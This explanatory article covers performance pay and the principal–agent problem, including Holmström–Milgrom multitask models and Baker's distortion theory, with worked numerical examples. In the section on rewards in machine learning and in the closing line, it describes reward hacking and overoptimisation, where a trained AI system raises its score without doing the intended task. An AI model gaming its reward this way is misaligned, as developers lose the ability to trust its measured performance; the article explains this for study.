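# How performance-based rewards distort the behaviour of optimised agents

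## Principals, agents and performance measures

A performance-based reward is a payment or numerical score that rises with some measured result. Employers use such rewards to get more or better work from their staff, and developers of artificial intelligence use them to train software. Both can seldom measure everything they want, and the behaviour they get follows what they do measure. Economists have studied this difficulty since the 1970s as the principal–agent problem. The principal wants work done and sets the reward, and the agent is the one whose behaviour the reward is meant to shape. An optimised agent is a person who chooses their behaviour to raise a reward, or a system trained to raise one.

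A school authority, for example, wants its pupils to learn. If it could see how hard and how well a teacher taught, it could pay her for that directly, but it cannot sit in on every lesson. It therefore sets a test and uses the score as the performance measure, which is the quantity that the authority observes and on which the reward depends. But the authority values learning, including whatever the test leaves out.

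The contract is the rule that turns the measure into pay. Under a fixed wage, the teacher might earn $50,000 whatever her pupils score. Under a piece rate, a fixed payment for each unit of output, she might earn $40,000 plus $1,000 for every point by which the class average rises. Incentive strength, written α, is how much the reward grows for each extra unit of the measure. It is $1,000 per point under this piece rate and zero under the fixed wage. With a bonus, the incentive depends on the current class average. Suppose she earns $48,000 and a further $5,000 if the average reaches 70. She has a lot to gain from one more point if the average is 69, but almost nothing if it is 50 or 85.

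### The model with one task

In economists' simplest model of such contracts, the teacher has one task and chooses only how much effort, t, to put into it. Effort costs her t²/2, counted in money, so each unit costs her more than the one before. Each unit is worth 1 to the authority. The test measures her effort with an error ε, which averages zero and represents everything she does not control, such as an easy paper or an outbreak of flu on the day. Her pay is s + α(t + ε), where s is the salary.

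If she does not mind risk, she maximises her average pay minus the cost of effort, s + αt − t²/2. One more unit of effort adds α to her pay and t to her cost, so she chooses t = α. With a fixed wage (α = 0), she makes no effort. The model treats effort purely as a cost, so it leaves out teachers who would teach well without performance pay.

The authority does best by choosing the α that maximises the joint gain, which is the value of the effort minus its cost, t − t²/2. The salary s only moves money between the two sides, so the authority can lower it until the teacher is just willing to take the job, and keep any increase in the joint gain. Since t = α, the joint gain is α − α²/2, which is highest at α = 1, where it equals 0.5. It falls to 0.375 both at α = 0.5, where the teacher leaves undone some work that would have been worth more than it cost her, and at α = 1.5, where her last hours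 of work cost more than they are worth.

An incentive of α = 1 in effect sells the job to the teacher. She gives up salary and keeps the full value of what she adds, like a taxi driver who rents a cab for a flat fee and keeps the fares. This may require a negative salary, which few people could afford. If the salary s cannot fall below zero and she has no better offer elsewhere, the authority keeps α(1 − α), which is largest at α = 0.5.

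Most people also dislike pay that swings with luck. Let σ² be the variance of the error in the test and r the strength of the teacher's aversion to risk. Her pay contains the term αε, whose variance is α²σ², and in the standard version of the model (normally distributed errors and a constant aversion to risk) bearing that risk costs her rα²σ²/2. Working harder does not change the risk, so she still chooses t = α. But the authority must now compensate her for the risk with a higher salary, and the joint gain becomes

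α − α²/2 − rα²σ²/2.

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives 1 − α − rσ²α = 0, and hence

α = 1/(1 + rσ²).

With no noise, or no aversion to risk, the best α is 1, as before. It falls to 1/2 when rσ² = 1 and to 1/4 when rσ² = 3, so incentives should be weaker when the test is noisier or the teacher more cautious. Even the best contract of this kind recovers only part of the loss. At rσ² = 1 the joint gain is 0.25, half of what it would be without risk. A piece rate at full strength would then produce no joint gain, because the compensation for risk would use up the whole gain from the extra effort.

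Pay in this model can be too weak or too strong, but it cannot misdirect effort, because the teacher has only one task, the test measures exactly that task, and she cannot influence the test's random errors. Distortion is the gap between the mix of actions that a reward induces and the mix that the principal would choose, so it requires at least one more action. This could be a second task that the test measures badly, as in the multitask model, or a way of raising scores without teaching.

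### The average effect of incentives

Experiments generally support the prediction that stronger pay incentives raise output. In *Do Women Respond Less to Performance Pay?*, Bandiera, Fischer and colleagues (2021) pooled 17 experiments, nine in laboratories and eight in the field, with a total of 8,791 subjects. Every experiment involved real work, measured each person's output, and compared at least two pay schemes, one of which gave clearly stronger incentives. The laboratory subjects did tasks such as stuffing envelopes and solving mazes. The field subjects included fruit pickers in the UK, bike messengers in Switzerland and factory workers in China.

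Output in these jobs is measured in different units, so the researchers expressed each effect in standard deviations of output among men on the weaker scheme. They assumed that the true effects of the experiments vary around a common average, and estimated the average and the variation together. Stronger incentives raised men's output by an average of 0.36 standard deviations (95% interval 0.19 to 0.53), and women responded slightly more. If output follows a normal curve, a gain of 0.36 standard deviations would move a worker from the middle of the group to about the 64th percentile.

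Results varied widely around the average, with estimates from single experiments ranging from −0.15 to 1.01 standard deviations. Ten of the 17 experiments showed a statistically significant increase. If someone repeated the whole set, Bandiera and colleagues would expect a significant increase in 53% of cases and a significant decrease in fewer than 1%. The kinds of incentives that economists test therefore sometimes have little effect, but they rarely reduce output across a whole group.

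The search covered only papers from 1990 to 2012, and usable data existed for only 17 of the 29 eligible studies. The researchers left out experiments in which people could choose their own pay scheme, so the figure misses any tendency of performance pay to attract more productive workers. It also doesn't give the effect of any particular α, since the schemes ranged from piece rates to tournaments and closer monitoring. Macera (2025), in *The roles of selection and practice in mitigating negative responses*, cites the same average as evidence that incentives work, along with a few experiments in which large rewards produced worse results than small ones.

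A more basic limit is that the 0.36 refers to measured output. For example, counting how many exam papers were graded does not show whether the grades were right.

### Early statements of the problem

Several writers in the 1970s recognised that a measured result can differ greatly from what the principal wants. The management scholar Steven Kerr (1995) collected cases of organisations that reward behaviour they do not want in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of his 1975 essay. For example, society hopes that professors will teach well but rewards them almost entirely for research.

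The economist Charles Goodhart, writing on British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). People now usually state Goodhart's law more broadly: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more a society bases its decisions on a quantitative indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator and the more the indicator distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. Campbell's examples included private contractors in Texarkana whose fees depended on gains in pupils' test scores, and who taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test.

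### Rewards in machine learning

In reinforcement learning, a method of training software by trial and error, the developer acts as the principal and the system as the agent. The system chooses its actions using a policy, a mathematical function that takes in the current situation and gives a probability to each possible action. The policy is now usually a neural network, and the probabilities it gives depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. After the system acts, a program computes a number, called the reward, for what it did. The training algorithm then changes the parameters slightly so that actions which brought more reward become more probable. This change is called an update. Training repeats this cycle a very large number of times.

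A policy with two actions, A and B, and one parameter θ illustrates the arithmetic. Let the probability of A be p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and let A earn a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. If θ starts at 0, the policy picks each action half the time. The expected reward equals p, and its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at this point. If the algorithm adds this slope to θ, θ becomes 0.25 and p rises to 0.56. A second step raises p to 0.62, and further steps bring it closer to 1. In practice, the algorithm estimates the slope from a sample of actions and their rewards. The calculation would be the same if the scoring program had given A its high reward by mistake.

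A developer can specify the reward for a board game as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, but nobody has a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer. Developers therefore often train a reward model, a second network that scores outputs in place of human judges. They show people pairs of outputs, ask which is better, and fit the network so that the gap between the two scores predicts the choice. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer output A to output B is 1/(1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B))), where R_A and R_B are the scores. A gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring output, and a gap of 2 to 88%. Developers then train the policy on the scores, without anyone having to read most of its outputs.

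The developer uses a reward model roughly as the school authority uses the test, but the reward model is a less direct measure. People's choices between two answers are already an imperfect guide to what the developer values, and the reward model estimates those choices from a limited sample.

Incentive strength has no exact counterpart here. The teacher weighs α against her effort, but the simplest form of reinforcement learning has no penalty for effort, so doubling every reward does not change the best policy. How long and how hard the developer trains on the score matters more. Many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the system's original behaviour. The weight of the reward relative to that penalty then affects the system much as α affects the teacher.

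The two cases differ mainly in how the reward takes effect. The teacher wants the money, so she reads the contract, works out what will raise her pay, and can change her lessons before any pupil has sat a test. In reinforcement learning, the reward arrives after the action, and the algorithm uses it to alter the policy. The system need not want the score, expect it or represent it at all. Similarly, a breeder who breeds only from the fastest greyhounds will end up with fast greyhounds, though none of the dogs was trying to be selected. A capable system might still come to represent how its developers score it and act on that knowledge, but establishing whether a given system does so requires evidence beyond how it was trained.

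Findings about people may not all carry over to machines. Some mechanisms need only a gap between the performance measure and what the principal values, and a process that pushes the measure up. An agent with several tasks may shift effort towards those that the principal measures well. Gaming raises the measure through actions that add little or no value, and payment for quantity can lower quality. In trained systems, the corresponding failure is reward hacking, in which the system scores highly without doing the intended task. In overoptimisation, a closely related failure, true quality falls while an imperfect score keeps rising. Other mechanisms depend on what a payment means to the person who receives it, and researchers have shown them only in people. Motivation crowding is a fall in the wish to do a task for its own sake, or from duty, once payment is introduced. Choking occurs when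 someone who is trying hard performs worse under high stakes than they are able to.

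## Why paying for one task draws effort from another

Unlike the teacher in the one-task model, a real teacher also decides how to divide her time, and a test covers only part of what she could teach. Around 1990, supporters of paying teachers by their pupils' scores expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to give up encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to teach the basic skills in standardised tests, and preferred a fixed wage to a bonus based on so narrow a measure. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) modelled this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, and their model can be used to work out when the opponents are right.

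### The model with several tasks

The teacher now chooses how much effort to put into each of n tasks, and we write her choices as a list of numbers, or vector, t = (t₁, …, tₙ). This effort costs her C(t), measured in money, and gives the authority a benefit B(t). Both depend on the whole list, since an hour spent on one task can make an hour on another more tiring or more valuable.

The performance measures, or signals, are x = μ(t) + ε, where μ(t) is the average result of her efforts and ε is again random error. There may be fewer measures than tasks, and some tasks may not affect any measure. Pay is linear, so she receives a salary s plus a constant rate α for each unit of each measure.

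In the simplest version each measure tracks one task, so xᵢ = tᵢ + εᵢ. On average she earns s + α₁t₁ + … + αₙtₙ. As before, her effort does not change the risk she bears, so she works at each task until one more unit costs her exactly what it pays:

αᵢ = Cᵢ(t) for every task i.

Here Cᵢ is the marginal cost of task i, the cost of one more unit of it while her other efforts stay the same. With a single task and a cost of t²/2, this condition was t = α. Now each marginal cost can depend on all her efforts, so changing the rate for one task can affect how much she does of every other task. The authority again chooses the rates that maximise the joint gain, which is now B(t) − C(t) minus the cost of risk.

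How one task affects the marginal cost of another matters most. Economists write this effect as C₁₂. It is positive when the tasks are substitutes, as when both use up the same working day, and negative when they are complements, as when preparing one lesson makes another easier to teach. If it is zero, and the errors in the measures are independent, the authority can set each rate separately at

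αᵢ = Bᵢ/(1 + rσᵢ²Cᵢᵢ),

where Bᵢ is the value of one more unit of task i and Cᵢᵢ is how fast its marginal cost rises. With Bᵢ and Cᵢᵢ equal to 1, this is the 1/(1 + rσ²) of the one-task model.

### When the test covers only one task

Suppose the teacher divides her effort between basic skills (t₁) and reasoning (t₂), but the test measures only basic skills, so the authority cannot pay for reasoning and α₂ = 0. She still teaches some reasoning because she likes doing so, and stops when any more would become a burden. Her choice of effort therefore satisfies C₁ = α₁ and C₂ = 0.

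The authority can find the best α₁ by considering an increase just large enough to get one more unit of basic skills. That unit raises the teacher's marginal cost of teaching reasoning by C₁₂, so the teacher cuts reasoning by C₁₂/C₂₂ to bring the marginal cost back to zero. The authority gains B₁ from the extra basic skills and loses B₂ for each unit of reasoning cut, for a net gain of B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂.

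Against this stand two costs. The extra unit costs the teacher α₁, her marginal cost of teaching basic skills. Cutting reasoning saves her nothing at the margin, because its marginal cost was zero. The higher rate also exposes her to more risk. Her marginal cost of basic skills rises by C₁₁ because she does more of them, and falls by C₁₂²/C₂₂ because she does less reasoning, so the authority has to raise α₁ by C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂ to get the extra unit. Each unit of increase in α₁ adds rσ²α₁ to the cost of risk. At the best α₁ the net gain equals the sum of the two costs:

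B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ = α₁ + rσ²α₁(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂).

Solving for α₁ gives Holmström and Milgrom's formula:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

The numerator is the value of basic skills minus the value of the reasoning they displace. The incentive should be weaker when reasoning is more valuable (high B₂) or competes more strongly for the teacher's effort (high C₁₂). It should be stronger when the marginal cost of reasoning rises steeply (high C₂₂), because she then cuts reasoning by less.

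The denominator lowers the rate to allow for risk, as in the one-task model. Its inner bracket is how much the authority must raise α₁ to get one more unit of basic skills, so a smaller bracket means a more responsive teacher. Competition between the tasks makes the bracket smaller because she can take time from teaching reasoning. An authority that looked only at test scores could mistake her stronger response for a sign that the bonus was working especially well.

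When the tasks are complements, C₁₂ is negative, so the subtraction in the numerator becomes an addition. Each extra unit of basic skills leads the teacher to teach more reasoning as well. The authority should then pay more for test scores than it would if basic skills were her only task, and the best rate may exceed the value of the basic skills.

The formula also gives a negative rate when the reasoning displaced is worth more than the basic skills gained. The authority would then do best to penalise high scores. But if the teacher can lower her pupils' scores without any loss to herself, a penalty would only lead her to do that, so the authority does best to pay nothing for scores, even if the test has no error.

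### A worked example

Let the teacher's cost be

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − (t₁ + t₂).

The squared terms make each task more tiring the more she does of it. The term ½t₁t₂, which gives C₁₂ = ½, also makes each task more tiring the more she does of the other. The term −(t₁ + t₂) represents her satisfaction from teaching, which leads her to do some work without a bonus. We also assume she does not mind risk.

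Her conditions are t₁ + ½t₂ − 1 = α for basic skills and t₂ + ½t₁ − 1 = 0 for reasoning. Solving them gives t₁ = (2 + 4α)/3 and t₂ = (2 − 2α)/3. A unit of basic skills is worth 1 to the authority. The last two columns show the joint gain for two values of a unit of reasoning.

| α | Basic skills, t₁ | Reasoning, t₂ | Joint gain if reasoning is worth 1 per unit | Joint gain if reasoning is worth 2 per unit |
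|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

If both tasks are worth 1, the formula gives α = 1 − ½ = 0.5, which the table shows is better than either extreme. At α = 1, which would be the best rate if basic skills were the teacher's only task, the joint gain is no higher than under a fixed wage. Test results are three times as high, but she has stopped teaching reasoning.

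Even at the best rate, a bonus on basic skills alone achieves only a quarter of the improvement over the fixed wage that would be possible if the authority could measure both tasks exactly. In that case, the authority would pay 1 for each task, the teacher would supply 1.33 units of each, and the joint gain would be 2.67.

If reasoning is worth 2, the formula gives α = 1 − 2 × ½ = 0, so the authority should pay a fixed wage. Each extra unit of basic skills would displace half a unit of reasoning, which is worth just as much. A fixed wage is therefore best even though basic skills are valuable, the test measures them exactly and the teacher would respond to a bonus.

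Changing the sign of ½t₁t₂ turns the tasks into complements. The teacher then supplies 2 units of each under a fixed wage. With both tasks worth 1 again, the best rate is 1.5. At that rate she supplies 4 units of basic skills and 3 of reasoning, and the joint gain rises from 6 to 7.5.

Suppose the tasks compete again, as at first, but the authority can now measure reasoning imperfectly, such as by sending an inspector. Suppose also that the teacher dislikes risk, with r measuring how strongly, and let σ² be the variance of the inspector's error. If the inspector is exact, the best rate is 1 for both tasks. When rσ² = 1, the best rate is 0.5 for the inspector's mark and 0.75 for the test score. As the inspector becomes useless, the best rate for the mark falls to 0 and the best rate for the test score falls to 0.5, even though the test is still exact.

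A principal therefore cannot choose the right incentive for one task by considering only how well that task can be measured. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2018) describes two ways to encourage work that is hard to measure. The principal can base pay on whatever poor measure exists, or weaken the incentives on competing tasks so that the agent gives up less by doing the hard-to-measure work.

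### When a fixed wage is best

Contracts for commercial buildings often include a bonus for finishing on time, but contracts for home remodelling seldom do, although delays are common and can badly disrupt a household. Holmström and Milgrom attribute the difference to quality, which buyers can specify and check more easily in commercial construction because it is more standardised. They also mention a simpler explanation, that homeowners often change the design during the work, which would void a deadline.

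In their model, a contractor divides his time between speed, which the homeowner can measure, and care, which she cannot. Care includes courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice. How burdensome he finds the work depends only on his total time, so speed and care are perfect substitutes in effort. A job done without any care is worth nothing, however quickly he finishes. He is willing to work a certain amount, t̄, without any incentive because he prefers it to being idle. Beyond t̄, each further hour is a burden to him.

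Holmström and Milgrom prove that the best linear contract for this job is a fixed wage, even if the contractor does not mind risk. The proof compares the possible contracts:

- Under a fixed wage, he works for t̄, the amount at which his cost is lowest. He does not mind how he divides the time, so he is willing to follow the homeowner's instructions, and she chooses the most valuable mix of speed and care. The job has a positive value and he bears no risk.
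- Under any bonus for speed, however small, every hour that he moves from care to speed raises his pay and costs him nothing. He therefore spends no time on care, and the job is worth nothing. His cost is also no lower than under the fixed wage.
- Under a penalty for speed, he puts no effort into speed and works for less than t̄ in total. The two of them would gain more if he worked for the full t̄ on care alone, and the homeowner can already ask for that under a fixed wage.

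Even a small bonus can change the outcome abruptly. Suppose his cost is ½T² − T, where T is his total time, so that he works for T = 1 without a bonus, and the job is worth twice the square root of speed times care. Under a fixed wage, the best split of his time is half on speed and half on care, and the joint gain is 1.5. With a bonus of only 0.1 for each unit of speed, he works slightly longer but spends all his time on speed, and the joint gain falls to just under 0.5.

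If the homeowner had a rough measure of care, she could pay for both speed and care, but only at equal rates. Otherwise he would put all his time into whichever paid more. Holmström explains that the rate for speed then has to fall until paying for the rough measure of care is not too risky. If she has no measure of care, both rates must be zero.

The harm also depends on care being essential. If each unit of speed or care were worth 1 to the homeowner, regardless of the mix, the contractor's neglect of care would do no harm. A bonus of 1 would make him work for T = 2, and the joint gain would be 2, compared with 1.5 under the fixed wage.

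The argument fails if the contractor does no work without a bonus. Even with a bonus, he would spend no time on care, so no linear contract would make the job worth doing. The teacher example also changes if she gets no satisfaction from teaching. Her cost is then ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂, and under a fixed wage she teaches nothing. Under a bonus at rate α, she teaches α units of basic skills and no reasoning. The bonus doesn't reduce how much reasoning she teaches, because she would have taught none without it. The best rate is therefore 1, whether reasoning is worth 1 or 2 to the authority.

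Economists could ignore unpaid effort in models with one task. If the teacher taught only basic skills and enjoyed some of the work, she would do more at every bonus rate, but the best rate would stay the same. With several tasks, a strong incentive can do harm by drawing effort away from work people would have done without it. In this model, the teacher enjoys teaching reasoning as much as she did before the bonus but has less energy left for it. In motivation crowding, by contrast, the bonus would make her care less about reasoning.

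### Who owns the asset

Employees usually have weaker incentives than independent contractors. Holmström and Milgrom attribute this difference to who owns the equipment or other assets used in the work. For example, a driver may divide his time between making deliveries and looking after a truck. The firm can count his deliveries but can't easily measure how much his care adds to the truck's value.

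If the firm owns the truck, any payment per delivery leads the driver to neglect its maintenance, so a fixed wage is best as long as deliveries and maintenance are both valuable enough. If the driver owns the truck, he gains from looking after it. Without payment for deliveries, he would spend too much time on maintenance or use the truck too cautiously, so he needs a strong incentive to deliver.

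Suppose his cost is again ½T² − T, and each activity is worth twice the square root of the time he spends on it. An employee on a fixed wage works for T = 1, split equally between the two activities, and the joint gain is 3.33. If the firm paid him for deliveries, he would only make deliveries, and the joint gain would be at most 2.87. An owner who keeps all the receipts from deliveries works for T = 2, also split equally, and the joint gain is 4 before the cost of risk.

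The owner also bears the risk that the truck will lose value for reasons he cannot control. In this example, employment becomes the better arrangement once that risk costs him more than 0.67. In the model, employment is generally more attractive when the worker is more averse to risk, the asset's value is more uncertain, or the measure of current output is noisier.

Holmström and Milgrom took their main evidence from studies of the American electronics industry by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein, published in 1984 and 1985. Many firms employed their own salespeople in some districts and used independent representatives in others. The representatives worked entirely on commission and could sell other manufacturers' products, while the employees received fixed wages and could not. The best predictor of an employed sales force was managers' difficulty in measuring an individual's sales,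 for instance because people sold in teams. Firms were also more likely to employ their salespeople when activities other than selling, such as promoting new products, mattered more.

This pattern fits the model if salespeople also build customers' goodwill, which is hard to measure. It is a weaker test of the model because Holmström and Milgrom already knew the findings they set out to explain. They also offer a second explanation, that a firm can more easily stop its own employees from selling competing products.

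Fast-food chains show a sharper contrast in how people running similar workplaces were paid. McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees owned their businesses, paid the chain at most 10% of sales and kept what remained after costs. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive on sales or profit. In the model, a manager with a large sales bonus might neglect the long-term value of a restaurant someone else owns.

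Later research supports the measurement part of this theory but not the risk part. In *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries*, Lafontaine and Slade (2007) reviewed studies of when firms run their own sales forces and outlets. Three studies from the 1980s, two of them from the electronics research, found that firms more often employed their own sales forces when sales were hard to measure. Most of the franchising studies instead examined the cost of sending someone to check an outlet's cleanliness or food quality, and found that chains franchised more where checking was expensive. This result is consistent with the general theory of incentives, because a chain that can observe effort directly has less need to pay for sales.

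In all but two of the studies that Lafontaine and Slade reviewed, greater risk went with less company ownership, and neither exception was statistically significant. This contradicts the prediction that more uncertain sales favour employment because an employee on a fixed wage does not bear the uncertainty. One possible reason is that owners respond more to local conditions, which makes their sales vary more. Another is that cautious people choose both safer markets and weaker incentives. The studies also had to rely on rough indicators of risk, such as how many outlets closed.

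These failures weaken the explanation of who owns the asset, because the owner's risk makes employment worthwhile in the model. They do not affect the argument about the home contractor, which does not depend on risk. The studies also compare the contracts that firms chose, so they cannot show how much work people put into unmeasured tasks. Experiments that pay workers for quantity and then inspect quality, such as one in Chinese factories, test more directly whether workers shift effort away from quality.

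### How far the results depend on the assumptions

The model makes two assumptions that look unrealistic. The principal can offer only linear pay, although many real contracts include targets and lump-sum bonuses, and the agent chooses her effort once, before she sees any results. Holmström and Milgrom had shown in 1987 that, under certain conditions, a model with both assumptions gives the same optimal contract as one in which the principal can offer any pay scheme and the agent adjusts her effort as she sees results.

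If the agent chooses only once, linear pay is not the best contract. Holmström describes an example by the economist James Mirrlees in which the principal pays the agent a flat amount and punishes her severely if results fall below an extremely low threshold. Such results are very unlikely when she works hard, so she bears almost no risk. By making the punishment harsher and the threshold lower, the principal can get as close as it likes to the outcome it would reach if it could observe her effort, though no real employer pays this way.

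A pay threshold works badly once the agent can see her results as they come in. A salesperson who is far below her monthly target, or has already reached it, may hold back sales for next month. Under linear pay, the next sale is always worth the same to her. In the 1987 model, where the agent adjusts her effort continuously as her results accumulate, the best contract is linear in the final total and she works at a constant rate, the same answer as in the simpler model.

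This defence is limited because the 1987 result requires a constant aversion to risk and a cost of effort that works like a financial cost. Holmström and Milgrom consider it best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, in work where results build up through steady effort. Piece rates and sales commissions fit that description better than a teacher's influence on how pupils think as adults. Later economists have also defended linear pay because it can guarantee the principal a minimum return even when the principal knows little about what the agent might do.

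Some later models allow other forms of pay. In *Adverse Specialization*, MacDonald and Marx (2001) study tasks that compete for the agent's effort but are most valuable to the principal in combination. The best contract reserves large rewards for success in several tasks together, so that the agent comes to treat them as complements. Pay under such a contract typically does not rise with every improvement in results. A school could apply this by giving bonuses only to teachers who do well both on test scores and with an inspector. This approach requires some measure of each task, so it would not help the homeowner who has no measure of care.

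The 1991 model also treats the quality of each measure as fixed. In *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (2018), the principal decides how to divide limited monitoring capacity between two tasks, and pay need not be linear. The best division depends on how tempted the agent is to shirk each task. If the principal can improve its measurement of the neglected task, doing so may therefore be better than removing the incentive on the other.

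Holmström and Milgrom recognised that the agents in their model keep the same mix of tasks throughout, and suggested extending it to agents who learn from their results how difficult the work is. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) studies a related case, in which an investor rewards an entrepreneur for solving a problem but cannot see which approach she is working on, and the contract can change over time. Its author knows of no earlier dynamic version of the multitask problem.

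The fixed-wage result depends most on the assumption that effort moves freely between tasks. In the home-contractor model, an hour spent on speed takes exactly one hour away from care, so even the smallest bonus eliminates care. In the teacher example, the tasks compete less closely, and a moderate bonus is better than none if the two tasks are equally valuable. Holmström and Milgrom acknowledge that treating all tasks as equal substitutes rules out complementary ones. Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, allow for both substitutes and complements in a model of, for example, a manager with several projects. They find a further distortion, in which the agent concentrates too much effort on some tasks and therefore takes too little risk.

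This sensitivity makes the theory hard to test as a whole. Lafontaine and Slade note that multitask models predict the direction of an effect only in special cases. Whether two tasks are complements also depends on the definition used. Slade (1996), in *Multitask Agency and Contract Choice*, studied contracts between oil companies and Vancouver service stations that sold petrol alongside a second activity. Her model predicts weaker incentives for petrol sales when the second activity is highly complementary. This seems to reverse Holmström and Milgrom's result because they define complements as tasks that make each other easier to do, while her measures include how the price of one product affects demand for the other and whether the two businesses have good and bad periods together. When those periods coincide, a strong incentive on petrol adds to a risk the dealer already bears.

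## Why paying on an imperfect measure invites gaming

In the multitask model, a bonus does harm by drawing effort away from work that nobody measures. A measure can also fail by rising in response to actions the principal doesn't want. A teacher can raise her class's test scores by correcting her pupils' answer sheets after they have gone home, which teaches them nothing. This need not take any time from her lessons, so it can happen without the competition between tasks that drives the multitask model.

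Economists worked out the theory in the 1990s. George Baker published a model in 1992, and Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie followed in 1994 with a related one that has several actions and several measures. Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes each performance measure by two numbers, its distortion and its risk. The simplest version of the theory leaves out risk.

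### Value and measure as two directions

The agent chooses how much of each of n actions to take, written as a list a = (a₁, …, aₙ). The principal values the result at

f·a = f₁a₁ + … + fₙaₙ,

where fᵢ is the value of one more unit of action i. The measure records

g·a = g₁a₁ + … + gₙaₙ,

where gᵢ is how much one more unit of action i raises the measure. Effort costs the agent ½|a|², which is half the sum of the squares of the actions. This cost has no term that links one action to another, so doing more of one does not make the others harder.

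Pay is s + α(g·a). One more unit of action i adds αgᵢ to the agent's pay and costs aᵢ, so the agent chooses aᵢ = αgᵢ for every action, or a = αg.

The principal's values, f, do not appear in this choice. The principal can change α to get more or less of every action, but the measure always determines the proportions between them.

Putting a = αg into the joint gain, f·a − ½|a|², gives

α(f·g) − ½α²|g|².

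Setting the slope to zero gives α = f·g/|g|². If f and g are drawn as arrows from the same point, then f·g = |f||g|cos θ, where |f| and |g| are the lengths of the arrows and θ is the angle between them. The best incentive strength and the joint gain it produces are therefore

α = (|f|/|g|) cos θ and ½|f|² cos² θ.

A principal who could pay separately for every action would get a = f and a joint gain of ½|f|². An imperfect measure achieves at most a share cos² θ of that gain. The share is three quarters at an angle of 30 degrees, half at 45 and a quarter at 60. At 90 degrees the measure is useless, and the best α is zero. The length of g affects only the units. If a school marks its test out of 200 instead of 100, the best rate per point is half as large and nothing else changes.

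In the picture, the loss arises because the principal wants the agent at the tip of the arrow f, but pay can only move the agent along the line of g. The best α moves the agent to the point on that line nearest the tip of f, and the joint gain falls short of its maximum by half the square of the distance between those two points.

### An example with one useless action

Suppose the school authority now has a test that covers both basic skills and reasoning. The authority values each at 1 per unit. The teacher can also raise the score by altering answer sheets, which is worth nothing to the authority. Then f = (1, 1, 0) and g = (1, 1, 1). Since f·g = 2 and |g|² = 3, the best α is 2/3. The angle between the arrows is about 35 degrees.

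| α | Measured result | True value | Cost of effort | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.67 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.33 | 4.00 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 | −2.00 |

The joint gain would reach its maximum of 1 if the teacher did one unit of each kind of teaching and altered no answers. At α = 1 she does that much teaching, but she also puts a unit of effort into altering answers. That effort costs her 0.5, which the authority ends up covering through her salary. At α = 2/3 the authority accepts somewhat too little teaching in return for less gaming.

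The true value keeps rising down the table, even where the joint gain is negative. An authority that looked only at how much pupils learned would see each increase in α as a success. It would find that a rate of 2 is worse than a fixed wage only if it also counted the cost of the extra effort.

The outcome is worse if gaming does damage. If each unit of gaming destroyed 1 unit of value, so that f = (1, 1, −1), the best α would fall to 1/3. If it destroyed 2 units, the best α would be zero, so the authority would pay a fixed wage, as in the home-contractor case, though for a different reason.

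None of this depends on noise, since the test in the example has no random error at all. Feltham and Xie's model includes both problems. If r is again the agent's aversion to risk and σ² the variance of the error, the best incentive becomes

α = f·g/(|g|² + rσ²).

Suppose there were a second test that nobody could game, with g = (1, 1, 0) and enough error that rσ² = 0.5. Paying on it would give a joint gain of 0.8, compared with 0.67 for the exact test. The exact test is the better basis for pay only when rσ² for the second test exceeds 1, so a principal who picks the most precise measure available may pick the wrong one.

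Adding another measure can help even if what it records has no value in itself. Suppose an inspector can count altered answers exactly. The authority could then pay 1 for each unit of the test score and deduct 1 for each unit of alteration, which would remove the reward for gaming and raise the joint gain to 1. If the inspector's count is noisy, with rσ² = 1, the best rates are 0.8 for the score and −0.4 for the count, and the joint gain is 0.8.

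### When the measure is right on average

Baker's 1992 model needs only one kind of effort. The agent learns before working how much that effort will raise the measure in each case, but the principal does not.

Suppose an hour of extra help is worth 1 for every pupil. It raises the test score by 2 for half the pupils, because the test happens to cover what they are ready to learn, and does not raise it for the other half. On average, an hour therefore adds 1 to the score, which equals its worth. But suppose the teacher is paid α per point, can tell the pupils apart, and bears a cost of ½h² for giving one pupil h hours. She will then give 2α hours to each pupil whose score will rise and none to the rest. The best α is 0.5, which yields a joint gain of 0.25 per pupil. The gain would be 0.5 if the authority could pay for learning itself.

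Paying on this measure loses half the possible gain, although the measure is correct on average, because the teacher directs effort to the pupils for whom it raises the measure most. The share of the gain achieved is again cos² θ, with θ now calculated across pupils instead of actions. A measure is a good basis for pay when effort raises it most in the cases where effort is worth most.

### What the principal has to know

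These formulas give the best α for a principal who knows f and g, including every way of gaming the measure. An authority that had never thought of altered answer sheets would set α = 1 and expect a joint gain of 1, but would get 0.5. Each further way of gaming that is equally easy reduces the gain by another 0.5, so with two in total the authority would do no better than under a fixed wage. To game the measure, the agent has to know what raises it, so some principals hide their criteria or vary them at random.

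The equation a = αg also does not specify whether the agent comes to game the measure by reasoning, as a teacher might, or through training, as a software system can.

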